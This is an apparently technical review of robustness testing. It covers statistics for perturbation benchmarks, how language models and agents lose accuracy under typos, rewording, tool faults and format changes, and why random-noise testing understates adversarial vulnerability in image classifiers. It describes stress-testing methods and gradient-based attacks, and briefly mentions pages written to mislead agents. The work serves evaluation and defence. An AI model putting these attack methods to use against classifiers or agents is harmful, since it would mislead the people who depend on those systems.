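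Fixing the random seed does not remove sampling error. Saxena and colleagues used a fixed seed to make one altered copy of each item at each setting. They argue that cases where a milder setting did more harm therefore reflect true model behaviour, not sampling variance. The fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but different questions or a different random draw of the perturbation could still change it. With 869 questions and 88% accuracy, the standard error of a single score is 1.1 percentage points. The glass blur result is more convincing because it appeared in all four model families, although they all answered the same questions about the same altered images.

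Resampling items also doesn't account for the randomness of training. *uTHCD-C* trained each design five times on different parts of the data. EfficientNet's mCE was 0.91 and GoogLeNet's was 0.98, but each had a standard deviation of 0.16, so the difference is little reason to prefer either design.

### Comparing models item by item

When two models answer the same items, the tester should compute the difference between their scores on each item and then the standard error of those differences. Both models tend to score lower on the same items, so subtracting removes much of that shared variation.

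Suppose models A and B answer one perturbed copy of each of 1,000 items and get 80% and 82% right. If the two results are treated as independent, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.75 points, so it could easily be chance. But suppose only B is right on 4% of the items, only A is right on 2%, and the models are both right or both wrong on the rest. Comparing them item by item gives a standard error of 0.77 points and a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points in B's favour. The same paired method applies to one model's loss of accuracy between clean and perturbed versions of the same items.

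*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions. For typical language models with accuracy near 50%, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired one can detect about 8. If each model also answers every question many times and the tester averages the results, the detectable difference falls to 2–4 points, because much of the remaining variation comes from models answering the same question differently each time. Prompt wording adds further variation. *evalci* (2026) is free software that does paired comparisons and accounts for repeated answers to the same item.

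### How many draws a rare failure needs

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the model fails with probability p on each independent draw, the chance of seeing no failure in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n draws produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 draws. Showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. The same number of draws is needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is one in 10,000. If one draw fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

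Here too, n must be the number of independent draws. If a model makes no errors on ten copies of each of 1,000 items, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.03% when results on the copies are independent and 0.3% when they always agree. Using the number of items as n is the cautious choice.

These limits describe the failure rate across all items, and a few items may fail far more often than the rest. To set a limit for one photo, the tester has to draw many perturbations of that photo. If ten perturbed copies produce no errors, the tester can conclude only that the photo's failure rate is below about 26%. (The approximation 3/n is too rough for so few draws, so this figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).) Measures based on each item's worst few copies can reveal fragile items that cannot be identified from the average, but they also need enough draws per item.

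## Language models and agents under typos, rewording and changed formats

A tester can average a language model's answers in the same way as an image classifier's, but the result is harder to interpret. The model's training text almost certainly contained typos, and the tester usually has neither that text nor the computing power to retrain the model as a control. The tester can therefore measure how far accuracy falls, but not how much of the fall comes from the mismatch between training and test inputs and how much from the task being harder.

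### Fifteen changes to the same questions

Romanou and colleagues applied Brittlebench's fifteen perturbations to eight existing benchmarks in over 1,800 runs. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. In the other two, the model writes short programs (HumanEval) or solves arithmetic problems (GSM8K). The main models were two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six publicly downloadable models from the Llama and Qwen families.

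The table shows results for six of these models, averaged over the multiple-choice tests. For each group of perturbations, it gives the largest loss the researchers report, in percentage points. The last column gives the average loss over all fifteen perturbations, calculated from their detailed results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Mean of the four largest losses | Mean of all fifteen losses |
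|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

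Typos were the most harmful word change for six of the eight models, including GPT-5, which lost 9.32 points. Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss, 6.49 points, came from inserting runs of one to ten spaces after about a tenth of the characters. Paraphrases were mostly harmless and raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The exception was GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points.

The GPT-5 results are weak evidence of how that model performs at its best, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 74.0%, below the 75.7% of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. They chose the setting because many evaluators use it to save computing time, so the results are relevant to products that also run the model with minimal reasoning.

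The paper's headline figure is a fall of up to about 21%, and two of its results are close to that. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points, half its accuracy, when each question had five quotation marks at either end. Llama 3.3 70B lost 21.3 points on HumanEval, averaged over three groups of perturbations. Models copy broken words into their programs on this benchmark, and word changes alone cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Neither Llama result is typical of how a strong model answers a slightly untidy question.

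The effect of typos also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the researchers put a few worked examples before each question, typos lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 18.3 points, compared with 7.5 without the examples. They also applied two perturbations in a row to MMLU questions for Qwen3 8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and the size of the drop could depend on which perturbation came first. Real messages often contain several kinds of perturbation at once, so testing one at a time may underestimate the loss.

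Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing before answering helped only a little. Under typos, missing stopwords and extra spaces, its score fell 2.8 points without written reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%). In the main results, the same three perturbations lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. The reasoning experiment pooled all the questions and excluded those where the software could not find an answer in the model's output, so some of the loss in the main results may come from answers in the wrong format. A tester should count unreadable answers separately, because better instructions or a better parser may fix them.

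### The largest loss in a group

Romanou and colleagues calculate the "drop" for a group of perturbations by measuring accuracy under each one and subtracting the lowest result from the clean accuracy. An average would also count the milder perturbations, such as extra spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The drop also differs from an adversarial score, which would require searching for the most harmful change to each question separately.

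Taking the largest loss in each group also tends to overstate the loss, because chance errors partly determine which perturbation comes out worst. The overstatement is probably greater for word changes, which include six perturbations, than for the other groups, which include three each.

The choice of measure can change which model looks more robust. GPT-5 is more robust than Qwen3 8B by the mean of the four largest losses (5.1 points against 6.6). But Qwen3 8B has the lower average loss over all fifteen perturbations (2.4 points against 4.1), because nearly half of its total loss comes from quotation marks.

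The researchers also ranked the six downloadable models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation, and a single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were small. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. With six models, it falls to 0.94 if two adjacent models swap places and to 0.66 if the best model drops to fourth. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for padding with line breaks.

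Two models with nearly equal scores might also swap ranks on a different sample of unperturbed questions. The 63% figure isn't compared with how often that happens, so it doesn't show how many of the changes the perturbations caused. It is still a good reason not to choose between two close models based on one clean score.

### Splitting the variance

An average loss does not show whether a model fails on the same questions every time or on different questions under each perturbation. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the results. Suppose a model answers four versions of each of four questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

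| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Reworded | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The split is

total variance = variance between the questions' averages + average variance within a question

1. Ten of the 16 answers are right, so the overall accuracy is 0.625 and the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234.
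2. The variance of the four averages in the last column is 0.141. This part measures item difficulty, since it comes from some questions being harder for the model than others.
3. Within questions 2 and 3 the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and within questions 1 and 4 it is 0. The average is 0.094, which measures prompt sensitivity.

The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total, here 0.094/0.234 = 40%. For a model tested on several benchmarks, the researchers add up each part across the benchmarks before dividing.

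Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four multiple-choice tests.

Brittleness has to be read together with accuracy. A model that gets nine of ten versions of every question right has a brittleness of 100%, because no question is harder for it than any other. A model that gets every version of half the questions right and every version of the other half wrong has a brittleness of 0%, but most users would prefer the first model. The score also depends on the list of perturbations, and a harsher list would raise it.

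Guessing also raises the variance within a question. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question may pick a different option for each wording and be right a quarter of the time. This adds 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 to the variance within that question, although no perturbation made the model lose an answer it knew. The researchers attribute the high brittleness of MMLU and GPQA to many models having reached similar competence on them, so that most of the remaining difference between models comes from robustness. Guessing could be part of the explanation on GPQA, because its questions are very hard.

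The main limitation is that each model answered each version of a question only once. Some models give different answers to the same prompt, and the estimate of prompt sensitivity includes that randomness, so the researchers treat the estimate as an upper limit. With repeated runs of each version, the variance can be split into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and variation between runs. A check that needs fewer runs is to ask each unaltered question as many times as there are perturbed versions. If the variance within questions is almost as large as it was with the perturbed versions, the perturbations contributed little to it.

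### Other tests with typos

The effect of typos depends on how many there are and on the model. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested mild errors in French. They removed apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") or accents ("ecole" for "école"), or replaced letters with neighbours on a French keyboard. Each of the 4,200 original inputs has a lightly damaged version and a more heavily damaged one, which keeps the same errors and adds more. Even the heavier versions change only about 5% of words in the apostrophe tests and 10% in the accent and typo tests.

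On these versions, six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points overall, and keyboard typos lowered scores the most. Qwen3 32B lost 0.7 points, compared with 7.5 points from typos in Brittlebench. The languages, tasks and mix of errors differ, but much of the gap is probably because Brittlebench puts typos in half the words by default. The French figures are probably the better guide for a product whose users make occasional mistakes.

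Yu and colleagues also measured the squared error of the probabilities that the models gave to each possible answer. This error, called the Brier score, rose with the amount of damage to the input in all six models. In one example, removing accents from a question that required dividing 30,000 by 10 twice lowered Qwen3-14B's probability for the right answer before it changed the model's answer. Probabilities can thus show a loss before accuracy does. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones in the same family, but the harm to their probabilities wasn't consistently smaller.

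Differences between models can be much larger than this. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small models on sorting users' requests into categories such as "set an alarm". For robustness they used 500 requests from MASSIVE, a collection of commands to voice assistants, and concentrated on the 28 models with more than 30% accuracy on the clean requests. Swapping neighbouring words cost these models 2.2 points on average. Typos cost anywhere from 1.3 to 25.9 points, and clean accuracy did not predict which models would lose most:

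| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |

Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input that is prone to typos. Their own numbers support this only if nearly every request has them. If a share t of requests contains typos, the two models are equally accurate when

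71.8 − 11.7t = 62.4 − 1.3t

which gives t = 0.90. Unless more than 90% of requests contain as many typos as the test did, Qwen2-7B-Instruct will make fewer errors. Its loss is nine times larger, but it starts from a much higher score. The two models are also only one point apart on the misspelled requests, too little to separate them with 500 items and one random set of typos.

In the same experiment, converting the requests to lower case changed accuracy by exactly 0.0 points in all 28 models. The requests were probably already in lower case, so the result doesn't show whether the models are robust to capitals. Testers should report how many inputs each perturbation changed, because a perturbation can leave every input unchanged.

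Some changes treated as perturbations give the model a new task. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) put typos, doubled letters or missing letters into 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question, which gives a useful scale of severity. They also changed the answer options, for example by replacing a wrong option with "All of the above". In one example, a model that had correctly identified a type of interstellar gas switched to "All of the above" when that option appeared. In another version, they replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the right answer. They also altered instructions, for example by asking for four responses instead of two. These last two changes alter the right answer, so a lower score may mean that the new task is harder, and the results should be reported separately from those for typos.

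These results are specific to the models tested, several of which are now old. Most of those that Ganesh and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as their developers' best. A tester choosing a current model can reuse the methods but will need to measure the losses again.

### Agents: reworded tasks, failing tools and changed formats

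An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Its input includes everything those tools return, so a tester can perturb the tools as well as the user's request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

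The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the booking database ends in the right state. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

Their twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

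- Consistency (four metrics): whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, use similar actions in a similar order and cost about the same.
- Robustness (three): how well success holds up under reworded requests, tool faults and changed formats.
- Predictability (three): whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety (two): how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

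The three robustness metrics use the same formula:

robustness = min(accuracy under the perturbation / accuracy without it, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the perturbed ones scores 0.9. If it completes 84% of the perturbed tasks, its score is capped at 1. Because chance can lower a score but never raise it above 1, an agent that perturbations don't affect will average slightly less than 1. With only 26 tasks in τ-bench, this bias could matter.

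To test rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, missing capitals and small typos. On τ-bench, the simulated customer keeps this style for the rest of the conversation. Rewording a request without changing its difficulty is hard, as one of their examples shows. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris. The answer is the same, but the task is easier because the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

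To test faults, the software interferes with 20% of tool calls, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests. This is milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software then makes up to three attempts to recover the call, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

so the agent receives a fault in only about 2% of calls. In a task with ten tool calls, there is about a 19% chance that it sees any fault at all.

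To test changed formats, the software renames fields and tool parameters (flight_number becomes flightNumber), reformats dates and times, and wraps the tool's response in an extra layer, all without changing the information. An agent that reads "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" should still book the same flight.

Most models scored close to 1 for both tool faults and changed formats. The low rate of faults may partly explain this, and Rabanser and colleagues say that their format changes cover only part of what agents meet in use. Robustness to rewording varied much more. Most of the leading models coped well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little harm, while an agent on the open web may start a different search and never recover. The latest models generally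 handled rewording somewhat better than earlier ones.

The agents were also inconsistent when they repeated an unchanged task. The researchers ran each task five times and scored it as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The average over tasks was low for all models, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice where possible. Some reworded tasks will therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the rewording, and a tester needs to run the original tasks repeatedly to know how many.

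The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1%. Over two years of releases, the score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily.

### Average success, success on every version and adversarial success

Robustness to rewording could take the same value for an agent that fails one version of many tasks and for one that fails every version of a few. A tester can tell these agents apart by also counting the tasks on which every listed version succeeds. The small matrix of four questions shows how far the scores can differ:

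| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the three perturbed versions | 7 right answers out of 12 | 58% |
| Accuracy under the worst single perturbation | 2 right answers out of 4 | 50% |
| Right on all three perturbed versions | Question 1 only | 25% |

Models with the same average accuracy can differ in how often they get every version of a question right. Suppose a model gets 95% of answers right over fifteen versions of each question. If it fails every version of 5% of the questions, it gets every version right on the other 95%. If it never fails more than one version of a question, its errors affect 15 × 5% = 75% of the questions, and it gets every version right on only 25%. Adding versions can lower this score but never raise it, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same list of versions.

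The fair comparison for an agent's success on all five reworded versions of a task is its success in all five of five runs of the original, because randomness also lowers the score. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will succeed in five in a row only 59% of the time, even with no perturbation.

Success on every listed version can overstate adversarial accuracy, because the list was fixed before anyone saw the model's answers and its fifteen versions are a tiny part of all the typos and rewordings that leave a question's meaning intact. The model answered question 1 in the matrix correctly under three changes, but an attack might find a fourth that makes it fail. If the budget includes all the listed versions, adversarial accuracy is at most the 25% in the last row. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their tests, so their robustness score doesn't measure how an agent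 handles a web page written to mislead it, even when the score is near 1.

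## Why a good average says little about the worst case

A model can answer correctly under thousands of random perturbations and still fail on an input very close to the original. This is because random noise spreads its changes over every colour value of an image, most of which don't affect the answer, whereas an attack puts the whole change into the one combination that leads to the nearest error. The size of the difference is simplest to calculate when a flat surface separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

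### The distance to the nearest error

Take one photo that the model classifies correctly, and think of it as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value. A CIFAR-10 picture is then a point in 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface where the model's answer changes. Suppose that this surface is flat, that it lies at a distance D from the photo, and that every image beyond it is an error. The error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ follows in four steps:

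1. Only movement straight towards the boundary matters. Noise in the other 3,071 directions, at right angles to that one, moves the photo parallel to the boundary.
2. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the movement towards the boundary is a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. The noisy photo is an error if this movement exceeds D. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ).
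4. Solving for D gives

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below 50%.

Ford and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original picture. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away, and very few are much nearer, because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in high dimensions (*Persistent Classification* (2024) gives a proof and a simulation). An attack can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the noise. If a picture had only three colour values, the same noise would typically move it by 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

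The formula also works in reverse. If the nearest error is at a known distance, it gives the chance that one random draw is an error. With σ = 0.1:

| Distance to the nearest error | Error rate | Average number of draws per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

An error at distance 0.5 turns up in about 2.9 of every ten million draws. A tester would need about 10 million noisy copies of a single picture to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An attack that follows the gradient of the model's loss can often find it in a few steps.

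Testing more noisy copies is therefore a slow way to gain confidence that the nearest error is far away. If 1,000 copies with σ = 0.1 produce no error, the error rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence, which puts the nearest error at least 0.27 away if the boundary is flat. A million copies without an error raise that minimum only to 0.45. For ImageNet photos, Ford and colleagues note that even under very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away. In their illustrations, a change of size 5 is almost invisible.

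### Why the number of dimensions matters

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* uses an artificial task to show where the gap comes from. Each square image has one bright line, and the classifier has to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier that sums the pixels can get every image right from the total brightness, without using the direction of the line.

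Let the images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and let a be 0.001 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). An attack that darkens every pixel of a vertical image by 0.001 lowers the total by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784, just enough to reach the boundary. Random noise with σ = 0.001 changes each pixel by about as much, but the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the total typically changes by only √784 × 0.001 = 0.028. The noise would have to be √784 = 28 times stronger to have the same effect.

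This classifier has 100% accuracy on clean images and 99.7% under noise with σ = 0.01, which is ten times the change that the attack makes to each pixel. Its accuracy falls to 0% when the attack is allowed to change an image by a Euclidean distance of more than 0.028.

To change a classifier's output, random noise generally has to be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial change, where n is the number of input values. For an ImageNet photo of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, √n is about 390. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) obtains the same factor for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, under Gaussian noise and several other kinds.

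Fawzi and colleagues showed that the factor also holds for boundaries that curve gently. They studied partly random noise, in which an attack looks for the smallest harmful change using only m randomly chosen directions. That change must be about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. An attack limited to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see. The group tested the factor on four networks with 1,000 images each, varying m from a quarter to a hundredth of n. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

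In one demonstration, the attack could add only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in different sizes and places. It still made a network classify the photo as a pineapple, and the altered photo looks the same as the original. So a tester can't assume that an attacker needs control over every pixel.

The proof holds only if the boundary's radius of curvature is more than 5n/m times the distance from the input to the boundary. For purely random noise on an ImageNet photo (m = 1), that means more than 750,000 times the distance. Plots of real networks' boundaries showed low enough curvature when m was about a thousandth of n, but the purely random case requires much lower curvature. The factor of √n is therefore proven for linear classifiers and a good approximation for the networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested.

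Newer work confirms that the number of dimensions matters but does not settle why. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subject. Across several network designs, attacks needed less distortion as the resolution rose. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the effect also occurs in untrained image networks with random weights. In these networks, a single step along the slope usually changes the answer at a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and n is its number of dimensions. For a medium-grey CIFAR-10 picture, that would be about 0.5, up to a constant. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with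 smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU.

### The isoperimetric inequality

The formula for D assumes a flat boundary, but a related result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for error sets of any shape. It descends from the old result that, among fields of a given area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. The inequality replaces the area with the probability that a noisy image lands in the error set, and the length of the fence with the extra probability gained by widening the set a little on all sides. For a given starting probability, the shape that gains least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

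A flat boundary is therefore the best case for a given error rate, because any other shape puts at least as many noisy images close to an error. If μ is the error rate under noise with standard deviation σ, then

share of noisy images within distance r of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

If a model's error rate in noise is μ = 1% and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. Training can change these bounds only by lowering the error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues measured these distances for five image classifiers and found them close to the largest that the inequality allows.

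However, the inequality concerns the noisy images, and a tester usually wants to know about the clean one. Suppose a model correctly classifies everything within a distance of 5.7 from a clean CIFAR-10 image and misclassifies everything further out. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies land beyond 5.7, so the error rate is the same as in Ford and colleagues' example. Yet the error nearest to the clean image is 5.7 away instead of 0.23. A real network is unlikely to have such an error set, but the example shows that errors in noise don't logically imply an error close to the clean input.

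Several theorems try to close this gap, and to do so they have to assume something about the clean distribution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine one for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to a uniform spread over all possible images. If the classifier gives that class less than half of the space, then

share of the class that is misclassified or within r of a different answer ≥ 1 − U · e^(−πr²)/(2πr)

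For a class spread evenly over the space of possible images, U = 1, and at least 99.3% of its images are within a distance of 1 of an image that gets a different answer. But photos of cats fill only a tiny part of that space, and once U passes about 145, the bound for r = 1 drops below zero and guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the space that real image classes occupy shrinks exponentially as the resolution rises, so U grows far beyond 145. Attacks still became easier, so the theorem can't explain the weakness of real networks. The group leaves open how much of it comes from geometry and how much from the design of the networks.

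### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby errors

For clean images, then, the link between noise and attacks has to be measured. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used a PGD attack to look for the nearest error within a distance of 1. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ away. Most images came close to this ratio, both in networks trained on clean images and in networks trained with noise. The largest deviation was in a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), where the errors were further away than a flat boundary would give. For some images, the attack may have missed closer errors.

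For one CIFAR-10 picture, the model misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.05, so the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.11. The attack found one at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the errors that the noise had produced, each about 2.8 away from the picture. The average was itself an error, and it was only 0.33 away. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise unrelated to the mistake and leaves the part that all the errors share, which is the movement towards the boundary.

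From this evidence, Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors in noise are two signs of the same weakness. Researchers had treated the tiny changes found by attacks as a strange property of neural networks. On their account, a network that gets 1% of noisy images wrong should have errors about as close to the clean image as those that attacks find, just as a linear classifier would, so an oddly shaped decision boundary isn't needed to explain them. To move these errors farther away, a developer has to make the model almost perfect in noise.

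When the formula is applied to only one wrong answer, it can miss closer errors that give a different answer. An ImageNet network answered "miniature poodle" for 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo with σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula estimates that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246 from the photo, and a search for that answer found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

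### How rarely random noise finds the error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, start from the same geometry and draw a different lesson, which is that testing with random noise is a very inefficient way to find adversarial weakness. Their first theorem again assumes a flat boundary at distance D. The noise is a random point in a ball of radius R around the image, with R at least as large as D. Then

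probability of an error ≤ ½ · (1 − D²/R²)^(n/2)

The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(R² − D²). In n dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the nth power of its radius, so when n is large, even a slightly smaller ball has a tiny fraction of the volume. With n = 3,072 and noise up to ten times as long as D, the smaller radius is 99.5% of the larger one, but the probability of an error is still at most one in ten million. With noise up to twice as long as D, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁹⁰.

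To test this on real images, the group split CIFAR-10 into 45 tasks, each with two classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a small network on each. The experiment then had three steps:

1. For every correctly classified image, they computed the direction in which the network's error rose fastest. They tried 256 step lengths in that direction, up to a distance of 5, and recorded the shortest one that changed the answer.
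2. For every image on which this attack worked, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball, scaled to 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the attack.
3. They counted the image as sensitive to noise if any one of the 2,000 changes made the network wrong.

They repeated the experiment on pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST) and German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks and only the largest noise. The table shows the results on test images. For the three smaller datasets, the figures are medians over a selection of the two-class tasks.

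| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Open to the attack | 89.96% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of those, sensitive to noise up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.4% | 5.1% | – | – |
| Up to 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

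About 90% of the CIFAR-10 images were vulnerable to attack, but 2,000 random changes of up to twice the attack's length revealed this in only 0.17% of the vulnerable images. The ImageNet photos have 49 times as many colour values, and even noise ten times the attack's length rarely caused errors on them, as expected from the dimension factor.

The 40.57% figure is the median of only nine of the 45 CIFAR-10 tasks. Over all 45, the median is about 29%, and the results range from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks. The 40.57% is also far higher than would be possible under the theorem if the attack had found the nearest error. At one in ten million per draw, 2,000 draws would reveal an error in at most 0.02% of the images.

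The most likely explanation is that the attack was weak. It tried only one direction for each image, so its length is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. In some tasks, random changes no longer than the attack caused errors on up to 0.26% of the images, which proves that closer errors existed. If the decision boundary were flat, an error at about 0.6 times the attack's length would be enough to make half the images fail under the largest noise.

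One of the group's own examples supports this. The attack needed a change of length 1.94 to make a network misclassify a photo of a cat. Of 2,000 random changes ten times as long, 83 also caused a misclassification. Ford and colleagues' formula converts that 4.15% error rate into a distance of about 0.61 to the nearest error, less than a third of the distance the attack reported, so random noise was a better warning than the attack for this photo.

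In a last theorem, Sutton and colleagues show that a gap between the classes hides the errors. They consider two artificial classes that touch the boundary with no gap between them. Typical inputs then lie so close to the boundary that random noise causes errors at a steady rate, however many dimensions there are. If there is a fixed gap, the rate falls towards zero as the number of dimensions increases. The gap therefore protects a classifier from random noise, but it also makes random noise a poor way to find the classifier's errors.

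### Where the two accounts agree and where they part

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the length of the noise. Ford and colleagues increased σ for each image until 1% of the noisy copies were wrong, while Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times the length of the attack. For a CIFAR-10 picture with a flat boundary, the formula for D gives:

| Length of the noise, as a multiple of D | Chance of an error per draw | Average number of draws per error |
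|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 10⁻²⁸ | over 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 0.0000015% | 68 million |
| 15 | 0.011% | 9,100 |
| 20 | 0.28% | 360 |
| 24 | 1.0% | 96 |

Noise 24 times as long as D reveals the weakness about once in a hundred draws, and noise ten times as long almost never does. A tester using noise as a warning should therefore make it strong. For ImageNet photos, the noise would have to be about 167 times as long as D to reach an error rate of 1%.

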